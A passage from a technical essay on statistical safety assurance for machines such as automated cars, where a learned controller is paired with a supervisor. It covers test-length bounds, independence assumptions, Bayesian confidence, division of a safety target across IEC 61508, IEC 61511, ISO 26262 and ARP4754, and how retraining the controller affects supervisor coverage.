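Accident rates and miss rates have to come from tests, and the lower the rate, the more tests it takes to establish. Suppose the complete car, with controller and supervisor both active, has an accident with probability p on each trip. If trips are independent, the chance of n trips without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

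(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A car with a higher accident probability would have had at least one accident in the test more than 95% of the time.

Showing at most one accident in a million trips therefore takes about three million trips without an accident. A thousand cars making ten trips a day would need 300 days, and neither component may change in that time. One accident raises the bound to 4.7/n, so the team would then need 4.7 million trips in total. The car also has to be much safer than the target to have a fair chance of passing. If its true rate is one accident in two million trips, it will complete three million without an accident only 22% of the time. If its true rate is one in ten million, it will pass 74% of the time.

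### Where the product argument saves its tests

Testing the components separately seems to require far fewer tests. If the controller completes 3,000 trips without a failure and the supervisor handles 3,000 hazards without a miss, the failure probability and the miss rate are each at most about one in 1,000. Their product is at most about one in a million, from 6,000 tests instead of three million.

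There is no saving if the hazards are the controller's own natural failures. A controller that fails at most once in 1,000 trips needs an average of at least three million trips to produce 3,000 failures. More generally, showing a miss rate of at most m takes 3/m failures, and a controller that fails f times per trip produces that many in 3/(fm) trips, the same number needed to test the product fm directly. The shorter test is possible only because engineers stage or simulate the hazards, and its result is reliable only to the extent that those hazards resemble the controller's real failures.

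Each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so two of them guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. Using 97.5% bounds restores the 95% but lengthens each test from 3,000 cases to about 3,700. For the product alone, two independent tests without failures give more confidence than this, because a controller and supervisor whose true product exceeded one in a million would pass both tests less than 0.3% of the time. Sampling error is therefore a minor weakness compared with the choice of hazards.

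Suppose that 2,900 of the 3,000 staged hazards are frontal and 100 come from the side, and that the supervisor misses none. If 40% of the controller's real failures are side failures, the supervisor's miss rate could still be 1.2%, twelve times the claimed limit. Write wᵢ for the share of class i among real failures, nᵢ for the number of clean tests in that class and mᵢ for its miss rate. The chance of a clean result is about e to the power −Σnᵢmᵢ, so the results only establish that Σnᵢmᵢ is at most 3. In the worst case all the misses fall in the class with the fewest tests for its weight, and the overall miss rate is then

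3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ.

This equals 3/n only when the staged hazards have the same mix as the real failures.

Developers of automated cars mostly favour staged tests, which they call scenario-based testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that even complete coverage of a list of scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown. The results can support a reliability estimate only if the tester knows how often each class of scenario occurs in use and how cases are distributed within each class. Finding and removing many faults may also hardly change the failure rate. They cite an analysis of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. If the scenarios run in a simulator, there is also no rigorous method yet for converting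 the differences between simulation and reality into a figure for risk.

Importance sampling, a form of rare-event simulation, reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous demands more often than they occur in use and scaling down each accident by a known weight. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 2,000. If the simulator runs only such trips, each accident counts as 1/2,000, and 1,500 runs without an accident bound the accident rate from this source at 3/(1,500 × 2,000), or one in a million trips. However, the runs give no information about the other 1,999 trips in 2,000, and bounding those at the same level by random testing would again take three million runs. The method saves work where engineers have separate grounds for believing that ordinary trips are safe.

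*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions importance sampling together with cross-entropy methods, which shift the sampling step by step towards the demands that cause failures. It cautions that these methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model. For a supervised car, the search also has to find demands on which both components fail. A search for scenes that defeat the controller may settle on frontal hazards that the supervisor handles easily, and leave side hazards almost untested.

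### The case for nearly independent subsystems

The best-known argument for separate testing comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for at most 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour from dangerous sensing errors. Checking this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, which they equate to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

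They propose three sensing subsystems, built separately on different technologies. Each one judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car goes by the majority. A subsystem can make a "miss", where it takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, or a "ghost", where it does the reverse. Their assumption, which they call one-sided c-approximate independence, is that for any two subsystems

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs),

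separately for misses and for ghosts. If c is 1, two subsystems err together no more often than independent ones would. A majority can miss a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and there are three possible pairs. If each subsystem's miss probability is at most p, the majority's is therefore at most 3cp². Ghosts add the same amount, for a total of 6cp². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that around 10⁵ examples can replace 10⁹.

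The argument tolerates a fair amount of dependence. If one hour counts as one trial, a total of 10⁻⁹ requires the following:

| c | Highest p for each subsystem | Clean hours per subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 230,000 |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 730,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 million |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 23 million |

The amount of testing needed grows only with the square root of c, so even a c of 10,000 would require far less than the three billion clean hours of a direct test. The main question is whether anyone can put an upper limit on c.

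Separate tests of the subsystems can't establish the required joint error probability. Two subsystems can't err together more often than either one errs, so c is at most 1/p however dependent their errors are. Even if the team recorded all the subsystems on the same 230,000 hours and found no errors, the upper bound on the joint error probability would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for each subsystem alone. Confirming the required joint probability for a single pair would take about 18 billion error-free hours, six times as many as testing the complete system.

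The limit on c therefore has to come from engineering judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that stray metal objects can confuse radar but hardly affect a camera, while bad weather does the opposite. Fog and heavy rain impair both camera and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, called ghosts. They count misses and ghosts separately, so these errors do not coincide. They add that ghosts in thick fog would make the car drive slowly, so a needless emergency stop would be less dangerous.

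One rare condition can account for most of the probability of a joint miss, even though these are sensible reasons to expect a low c in familiar conditions. Suppose that in one hour out of 10,000, conditions are so bad that each of two subsystems misses a danger with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and that neither errs at other times. Each then has a miss probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would meet the requirement if c were 1. But they miss together with probability 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the target, so c is 10,000. Knight and Leveson's experiment did not deliberately include such a condition, yet programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

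For a controller and a supervisor, the same assumption would give a system failure probability of at most c × f × m, where m is the supervisor's average miss rate over all demands. Here c × m is an upper limit on the miss rate among the controller's failures, so assuming a value for c amounts to assuming the coverage that the tests were meant to measure. In the earlier example with easy and hard demands, m was 0.105 and the true miss rate among those failures was 0.43, so c was about 4.

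Later work gives less credit for separate tests. Terrosi and colleagues, writing about controllers and supervisors in general, call the saving "illusory" because coverage depends on the controller. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which has a voting rule like Mobileye's. The car switches to a safe fallback trajectory if its state violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. Even with this redundancy, the paper requires each channel to keep its original integrity level, the grade of rigour a safety standard demands.

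A team can reduce testing by a smaller amount, without assuming independence, if it records every failure of each component while testing the complete system. Littlewood and colleagues examined this in 2000 for two channels with known failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005. Before testing, they treated every joint failure probability between 0 and 0.0005 as equally likely. After 10,000 demands without a joint failure, an assessor who ignored the channels' separate failures could be 95% sure that the joint probability was below 0.000286. If the assessor also knew that one channel had failed ten times and the other five, never together, the limit fell to 0.00018. Reaching that limit without the record of separate failures would have taken about 16,600 demands without a joint failure.

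The record can also raise the estimated probability of joint failure. When all five failures of the better channel coincided with failures of the other, the assessor's median estimate rose from 0.000375 to 0.00044. The result also depends on how the assessor describes their initial beliefs. With the family of distributions that statisticians find most convenient for this problem, the extra records make no difference.

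### What each test design leaves out

Engineers have several ways to test a supervised machine, and each leaves some outcomes out.

| Test design | What it measures best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of runs with and without the supervisor | Net change in accidents | Whether a remaining accident is a miss or an induced one |
| Replay with braking enabled only just before a known crash | Coverage of that crash | Induced accidents, and anything that happens after the rescue |
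| Restored checkpoints | Whether the fallback works from a given moment | Situations that the original runs never reached |
| Fault injection | The response to chosen faults | Natural failures unlike the injected ones |
| Full closed-loop runs with both components active | The accident rate of the pair | Whether an intervention was necessary |

*SafetyNet* (2021), which pairs a learned driving planner with a rule-based fallback layer, uses the first design. In simulation, the fallback layer reduced collisions by 95%. Its coverage must have been at least 95%, but the totals don't show whether the layer missed all the remaining collisions or caused some of them. Running the same scenario with and without the layer would help to distinguish these cases, but only until the first intervention, after which the runs diverge. *SafetyNet* also reports 29.5% more passive driving with the layer enabled,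 a drawback that a collision count would omit.

Replay removes this ambiguity by keeping the two runs identical until the last moments. Terrosi and colleagues excluded induced accidents and ended each run once the supervisor had averted the crash, so a car that stopped safely and was then hit from behind would have counted as a success. Checkpoints like those in RESCUE let the run continue after the intervention. But they start from recorded attempts in which nobody intervened, and a robot that has already recovered once may reach positions that none of those recordings contain.

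Fault injection is the easiest way to produce failures, but the coverage figures it gives are the least reliable, for the reasons given earlier. It can still show that a supervisor is unacceptable. Popov and Strigini suggest that an assessor could use certain injected faults as a minimum test of competence and reject any product that does not tolerate them. The assessor would not need to know how common those faults are.

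Full closed-loop runs are the only design in the table that counts missed and induced accidents in their natural proportions. They need no counterfactual to measure the accident rate, but they do need one to measure coverage, and the reconstruction can depend on small differences. In an invented log by Salako and Muhammad, the car twice approaches an object 22 or 23 metres ahead at almost the same speed, and the supervisor intervenes both times. The reconstruction classifies the first intervention as necessary and the second as needless.

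Small errors in this reconstruction can distort coverage badly, because needless interventions usually far outnumber necessary ones. Suppose a supervisor makes 1,000 interventions, of which 20 are necessary, and misses five other failures. Its coverage is 20/25, or 80%. If analysts wrongly label 2% of the needless interventions as necessary, they will count about 40 mitigated failures, and coverage will appear to be 40/45, or 89%. The controller will also appear to fail nearly twice as often as it does. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about labels out of their model.

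### Reusing coverage after retraining

Retraining changes the mix of controller failures, but an unchanged supervisor may still stop the same share of each kind. A team can then keep its coverage figures for the separate classes of hazard and update only the weights:

new coverage = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the measured coverage for class i and wᵢ is now the share of the new controller's failures in that class. The weights have to be shares of failures, not of demands, or the method repeats the error in the example with easy and hard demands.

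Version 3 of the retrained car had 40 failures in 10,000 trips, 30 of them to the side. With coverages of 0.9 for frontal failures and 0.2 for side failures, the formula gives an overall coverage of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. With only 40 failures, the true share of side failures could be between about 60% and 86%, so overall coverage could be between 0.30 and 0.48, even if the coverages for each class are exact. This range is still narrow enough to reject the old value of 0.76.

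If the failures happened in a simulator, the team could also replay all 40 with the supervisor running. Fifteen successes would give the same estimate of 0.375, with a wider interval of about 0.24 to 0.53. Reweighting is more precise because it uses the older tests, but it depends on the class figures still being valid. The replay is a good check because it doesn't depend on them. A clear disagreement between the two results would suggest that the failures within some class have changed.

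Both methods need failures of the new controller, which become rarer as it improves. A controller that fails once in 100,000 trips takes four million trips to produce 40 failures. On the road, reweighting would then require more trips than directly testing for an accident rate of one in a million trips. Reweighting remains practical in simulation, or for controllers that still fail fairly often.

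Retraining can change coverage substantially even if it affects few trips, because coverage depends only on the few scenes that end in a controller failure. Between versions 1 and 3, the outcome without a supervisor changed on the equivalent of 80 trips in 10,000, and coverage halved. In setting requirements for a comfortable ride, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to validate sensing on recordings of human drivers, because they expect any reasonable driving policy to have only a minor effect on the distribution of scenes. That may be true of scenes in general, but it doesn't mean that coverage will stay the same after retraining.

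Reweighting doesn't work when the new controller fails in ways that fit none of the old classes. The cautious choice is to assume zero coverage for such failures until someone has tested them. Even if all 40 failures fit the old classes, up to about 7% of future failures could still belong to a new one under the 3/n rule. With zero coverage for that 7%, the estimate for version 3 would fall from 0.375 to about 0.35.

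A shift within a class is harder to notice because the old figure for the class still seems to apply. In the hover study by Guan and colleagues, a single figure for "hover" became useless once more hovers fell below the tray's rim. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing classes according to whatever limits the supervisor. For a lidar-based braking rule, that might be the obstacle's height and the time left before impact. The controller's reason for failing may matter much less.

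### Adding confidence from before the test

The 3/n rule does not use anything engineers know before the test, such as the results of verifying the supervisor. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts from a prior distribution, which gives a probability for each possible accident rate, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when accidents are rare, its details strongly affect the answer.

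Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance a confidence θ that the accident probability per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

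For a test without accidents, the worst prior assumes that a car which meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car which doesn't is only just worse than the claimed limit p. The good car then gets as little credit as possible for its clean record, and the bad car has the best chance of matching it. After n clean miles, the confidence that the accident probability is at most p is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

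Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply this to fatal accidents. The limit p is the rate for American drivers in 2013, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the goal ε is a hundred times lower.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Not used (the 3/n rule) | 275 million |

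Strong prior evidence cuts the test to a quarter of its length, 69 million miles, but the test then adds little confidence. The assessor was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. The test raises their confidence in a much weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, from 90% to 95%. Most of that confidence therefore comes from work done before the car went on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could rest on a safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional methods. To justify 90% confidence in the whole car, the subsystem would also have to cover nearly all of the controller's dangerous failures.

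The method can also carry evidence over to a new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is certain that version B is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% confident of this needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor has no separate evidence that version B meets the goal, only the belief that it is probably no worse than version A.

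For a supervised car, this belief has to be about the controller and supervisor together. The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues showed that evidence that the new controller fails less often isn't enough. An assessor who is 99% sure that retraining improved the controller may be much less sure that it improved the car.

Salako and Muhammad apply the method to the supervisor's individual decisions, and show how much further testing a single error can require. An error is either a needless intervention or a missed one. Until an error occurs, it makes no difference whether the log would record its type. In one example, an error follows about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. Restoring 95% confidence then takes about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions if the log does not give the error's type, and about 10¹³ if it does. More are needed when the type is known because a sceptical assessor may believe that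 a good supervisor almost never makes that kind of error, so one instance is strong evidence of a bad supervisor. If the assessor can't rule out that a good supervisor would never make it, no amount of further testing is enough. Leaving out the type of error therefore gives the more optimistic answer here, so it can't be assumed to be a cautious simplification.

These calculations assume that decisions are independent, but successive decisions on the same road are not. Salako and Muhammad also tried a model in which the outcome of one decision can influence the next. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, confidence rose at first as error-free decisions accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero. A very long error-free run may mean that the supervisor is good, or that conditions have stayed easy.

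## Dividing a safety target between the two components

A development team usually knows the accident rate it must achieve before it builds either component, and has to derive each component's requirement from that rate. The target itself often comes from dividing a broader one. Littlewood and Rushby repeat an explanation of this kind for aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these conditions should be expected to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each condition is allowed a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

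The budgets of separate hazards add up, but a controller's failure rate and a supervisor's miss rate multiply. Leaving induced accidents aside,

required coverage = 1 − target / controller failure rate.

For a target of 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, this gives the second column of the table. The other two columns set aside 2 × 10⁻⁷ for induced accidents and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for common causes, leaving 6 × 10⁻⁷ for all other controller failures that the supervisor does not mitigate.

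| Controller failures per hour | Required coverage | Required coverage after allowances | Largest share of controller failures with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.9999 | 0.99994 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.999 | 0.9994 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 0.994 | 1 in 500 |

The requirement in the last column may be the hardest to meet. With the weakest controller, the target allows at most one controller failure in 50,000 to come from something that also disables the supervisor, such as heavy spray. If common causes alone led to 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, no level of supervisor coverage would be high enough to meet the target.

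The allowance for induced accidents limits how often the supervisor may raise false alarms. If 5% of false alarms cause an accident, the supervisor may raise only one per 250,000 hours. If the fallback is gentle enough that only 0.1% cause an accident, it may raise one per 5,000 hours. A better controller relaxes the requirements on coverage and shared causes, but it does not relax the limit on false alarms.

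A more reliable controller also reduces the number of failures needed to test the supervisor. By the 3/n rule, showing a coverage of 0.99994 takes 50,000 controller failures without a miss, while showing 0.994 takes 500. Collecting either number of failures naturally still takes about five million hours.

### Risk reduction in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes a machine's ordinary control system from the safety-related systems that act when control fails. The two are much like a controller and its supervisor. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains how the standard expresses the division of work between them. If a safety function fails on 0.5% of demands and there is one demand a year, a hazardous event occurs on average once in 200 years. The function's risk reduction factor is therefore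 200, the reciprocal of its failure probability.

The standard groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Without allowances, the three controllers need supervisors with miss rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which are just within SIL 3, SIL 2 and SIL 1. The allowances lower the permitted miss rates to 6 × 10⁻⁵, 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻³, so each supervisor must meet the next higher SIL.

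The middle column applies only to functions that face less than one demand a year on average. A controller that fails 10⁻² times per hour in a car driven 400 hours a year creates about four demands a year, so the last column applies. That column suits equipment that breaks and stays broken until the next demand. If a supervisor instead misses a fixed share of hazards, its misses per hour depend on how often the controller fails. With a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, it misses 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour when paired with the weakest controller and 10⁻⁸ when paired with the best. Changing only the controller could therefore change the supervisor's apparent level.

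A safety integrity level also doesn't measure coverage. In a draft of the standard, IEC (1997) accepts that engineers can calculate only the hardware part of the failure probability and must rely on judgement for design faults. To avoid gaps in what the safety functions cover, the draft requires engineers to identify the hazards first and then specify safety functions for each.

### How much credit the controller gets

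Under the 1997 draft, a team can leave the control system outside the standard if it meets four conditions:

- Operating experience, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database supports the claimed rate of dangerous failures.
- The claimed rate is no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- The team has determined all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and taken them into account.
- The control system is separate from the safety-related systems and independent of them.

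IEC's 2005 summary of the published clause, reprinted in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, lists essentially the same conditions.

The second condition limits how low a failure rate the team can claim for the controller. Even if a fleet's records suggested a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the team could claim only 10⁻⁵. To reach 10⁻⁶ after allowances, it would need a supervisor with a coverage of 0.94. Claiming a lower rate for the controller would make it a safety-related system, subject to the whole standard. According to Lundteigen, the current edition, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in such systems, so the team cannot claim a lower rate for a learned controller.

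The reliability that can be claimed for the supervisor is also limited. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft of the next edition, allows no claim of a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system. IEC considers these values the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

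The process industry has its own version of the standard, IEC 61511. In the 2003 edition, since replaced, IEC (2003) limits an ordinary control system used as a protection layer to a risk reduction factor below 10, and warns that part of the control system may also have started the event. This warning applies to a learned controller because its failures are the demands on the supervisor. A low failure rate already reduces the number of demands, so treating the controller as a protection layer against its own failures would count that low rate twice.

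### What counts as independent

The 2003 edition also allows a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together to meet a SIL 3 requirement, which is an application of the product rule. If the two systems fail on 0.5% and 5% of demands, the product is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is within SIL 3. But if a fifth of the better system's failures have a cause that also disables the other system, those failures alone contribute 10⁻³. This brings the total to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, which meets only SIL 2.

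The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 lets engineers treat systems as independent when dividing a target only if the systems:

- use totally different approaches and different types of equipment;
- share no parts or services, such as power supplies, whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously;
- share no procedures for operation, maintenance or testing;
- are physically separated, so that foreseeable failures do not affect both.

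A camera-based network and a lidar-based braking rule might meet all of these conditions and still tend to fail in the same situations. A team that cannot meet the conditions may instead show by analysis that the probability of a dependent failure is low compared with the overall requirement. The joint failure rate depends more directly on this probability than on the conditions. For the weakest controller in the table, the team would have to show that at most one failure in 50,000 has a shared cause.

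IEC 61511 calls for an assessment of common causes of failure between protection layers and the control system, but the assessment can be qualitative. One of its examples is a substance that plugs both relief valves and sensors. The standard also discourages sharing a sensor or valve if its failure would both create a demand and disable the protection. A team may share one only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. A braking supervisor that uses the controller's camera would need such an analysis.

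### The two shutdown systems at Sizewell B

At the Sizewell B reactor, the primary system's share of the target is a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. The claim for the simpler secondary system could rest on it probably having no design faults. Much of the primary system's complexity comes from testing itself and managing redundant hardware, which keep it available.

Littlewood and Rushby turn their bound for such a pair into a rate by multiplying it by the number of demands per unit of time, d:

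rate of failed shutdowns ≤ d × (C + PA × PB).

With two demands a year, the primary system alone would fail to shut down the reactor up to once in 500 years. Littlewood and Rushby's illustrative values of 10⁻⁵ for common faults and 10⁻² for the probability that the secondary system is imperfect give a bound for the pair of 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per year, or once in 25,000 years. These are not the plant's official figures. Common faults contribute half of the pair's bound, so even a secondary system known to be perfect would only halve it.

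A low demand rate accounts for much of the safety in the reactor example. A driving controller that fails 10⁻² times per hour would create 88 demands a year if it ran continuously, 44 times as many.

Littlewood and Rushby mention a similar division in some heart pacemakers, where a purely hardware "safety core" backs up a more complex firmware-driven system.

### Integrity levels in cars and aircraft

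ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Its 2018 edition lets engineers split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, as B and B, C and A, or D and ordinary quality management. The last option suits a supervised controller because it places nearly all the safety burden on the supervisor. Törngren and colleagues describe the same idea, with a monitor that checks the limits of safe operation and a main driving channel that can have a lower safety level.

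These levels specify how rigorously engineers must develop and check an element, not how likely it is to fail. The standard allows two level B elements to replace one level D element, but this does not establish the pair's joint failure rate. BMW's framework for its Personal Pilot does not use this substitution.

A supervisor must also be working when it is needed. One of Törngren and colleagues' design principles is that the car must move to a minimal risk condition if the supervisor fails. If the supervisor were down for one hour in 1,000 without anyone noticing, this alone would add about 0.001 to its miss rate, which is more than the total of 0.0006 allowed when the controller fails 10⁻³ times per hour.

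The aircraft guideline ARP4754 contains a comparable rule. As Littlewood and Rushby described it in 2010, a system that needs Level A, the highest level of assurance, can consist of a Level C operating channel and a Level A monitor. One reason for such architectures was certification authorities' concern that careful development alone might not give enough confidence in complex, flight-critical software. The latest revision, ARP4754B, dates from 2023.

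Littlewood and Rushby thought their formula for monitored systems could provide a mathematical basis for this rule. But Level C still requires evidence about the operating channel, which would be difficult to produce for a neural network.

### Where AI fits in the standards

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC (2026) lists Part 1 as still in development after its vote closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition clarifies its scope for artificial intelligence but leaves most of the detail to other documents. IEC also lists new requirements on common-cause failures for Part 2, which covers hardware.

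The 2025 voting draft sorts AI software into three classes. It covers class I, which engineers can assess with existing methods, and covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III, for which no adequate methods are known, although integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs such software. A large driving network would probably fall into class III and would then remain outside the safety function, with a conventional supervisor beside it.

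ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three topics, one of which is the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The proposal for the guidance part of its successor, TS 22440, also includes conventional safety functions for AI systems in its scope. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. ISO published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

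### Can the controller change freely?

Developers often justify a supervisor by saying that it lets them update the controller without repeating the safety work. Hobbs and colleagues make this argument for proven safety mechanisms, but add that such a mechanism should increase confidence in safety, not replace all confidence in the controller.

A supervisor with a coverage of 0.9994 is good enough for a controller that fails 10⁻³ times per hour. If an update raises the failure rate to 10⁻² per hour and the supervisor's coverage stays the same, the failures it misses would alone cause 6 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, six times the whole target.

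The supervisor would have to meet the target even with the worst controller anyone might install if there were no limits on changing the controller. If that controller created one dangerous situation per hour, the supervisor could fail to bring about a safe outcome in only about one of every 1.7 million such situations. A proof can rule out errors in the switching logic, but braking on a wet road would also have to be that reliable.

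A team can allow limited changes by setting a condition on the controller and supervisor together. With the allowances above, a new controller is acceptable if its failure rate multiplied by the supervisor's miss rate on its failures is at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and if false alarms and common causes stay within their own budgets. If the controller fails a tenth as often, the miss rate can be ten times higher. If the second checkpoint of Terrosi and colleagues' driving network had only just met this target, the last checkpoint would have failed to meet it, because the supervisor's miss rate grew by a larger factor than the controller's failure rate fell.

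The rules differ in how clearly they require this reassessment. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 requires a further hazard and risk analysis whenever a later decision may change the basis of an earlier one. In its example, engineers expected a valve to fail either open or closed, but when they analysed the detailed design of the control system, they found that the valve could also oscillate, which created a new path to an accident. Engineers would face a similar change if a retrained network swerved instead of braking late. The draft also requires them to record the assumed demand rates and keep the analysis up to date until the equipment is scrapped. These requirements seem to cover retraining, but the team has to judge whether a particular update changes the basis of the analysis.

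In the process industry, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires a safety system's specification to state the expected sources and rate of demands, the response time and the highest acceptable rate of needless shutdowns. Retraining a controller can make any of these out of date. ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis of each change, and in a supervised car the system it covers includes both the controller and the supervisor.

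Everyday practice may be narrower. Lundteigen's account of change management deals with changes to the safety system, such as its logic, hardware and test intervals. A company that followed only this account could retrain the controller without anyone reviewing the supervisor. According to IEC, Part 3 of the new IEC 61508 adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. But Part 3 covers safety-related software, which does not include a learned controller outside the standard.

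The question is more open for the aircraft pairing, which assigns a level to each channel and includes no coverage figure that a new operating channel could make obsolete. In 2010, Littlewood and Rushby described adaptive control as "currently beyond the pale" for certification and left it to future work.

Service records can reveal some changes. Lundteigen describes how plant operators log each activation of a safety function, recalculate its failure rate at intervals and test the equipment more often if the rate is too high. A car maker could compare the number of supervisor interventions after an update with the number it had assumed. A higher number might mean that the new controller fails more often, though the count omits hazards the supervisor missed. More frequent testing helps only with faults such as a broken sensor.

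### What developers publish about their systems

Törngren and colleagues reviewed safety reports by General Motors and Waymo in 2018. The reports described duplicated critical subsystems and independent collision avoidance, but gave little detail about how the cars handled different kinds of faults or what happened when duplicated channels disagreed.

Several current designs, including NVIDIA's paired stacks, follow the same pattern. Waymo uses a validation layer to check the output of its learned driver. In Mobileye's Primary–Guardian–Fallback design, the guardian checks whether the primary system's plan is valid, and if it isn't, the car follows the fallback system's plan.

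The third part needs its own share of the target. Suppose that the primary system makes a dangerous plan 10⁻³ times per hour and the guardian wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of these. Suppose also that the guardian wrongly rejects a good plan 10⁻³ times per hour, and that the fallback's plan is dangerous one time in 1,000. Even if all these errors are independent, there are three ways to have an accident:

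| What goes wrong | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|
| The guardian accepts a dangerous primary plan | 10⁻⁶ |
| The guardian rejects a dangerous primary plan, but the fallback's plan is dangerous too | 10⁻⁶ |
| The guardian rejects a good primary plan, and the fallback's plan is dangerous | 10⁻⁶ |

The total is three times the target of 10⁻⁶, although the first row taken alone would just meet it.

Checking how a developer has divided its target requires the controller's failure rate without the supervisor, the supervisor's coverage of those failures and the rate of induced accidents, all for the same software versions and the same roads. Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless fleet, which are joint rates because both components were active. These rates alone do not show how many accidents the validation layer prevented or caused, or how often it intervened. An excellent controller whose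 supervisor rarely helps could have the same crash rate as a poor controller that depends on its supervisor every day.
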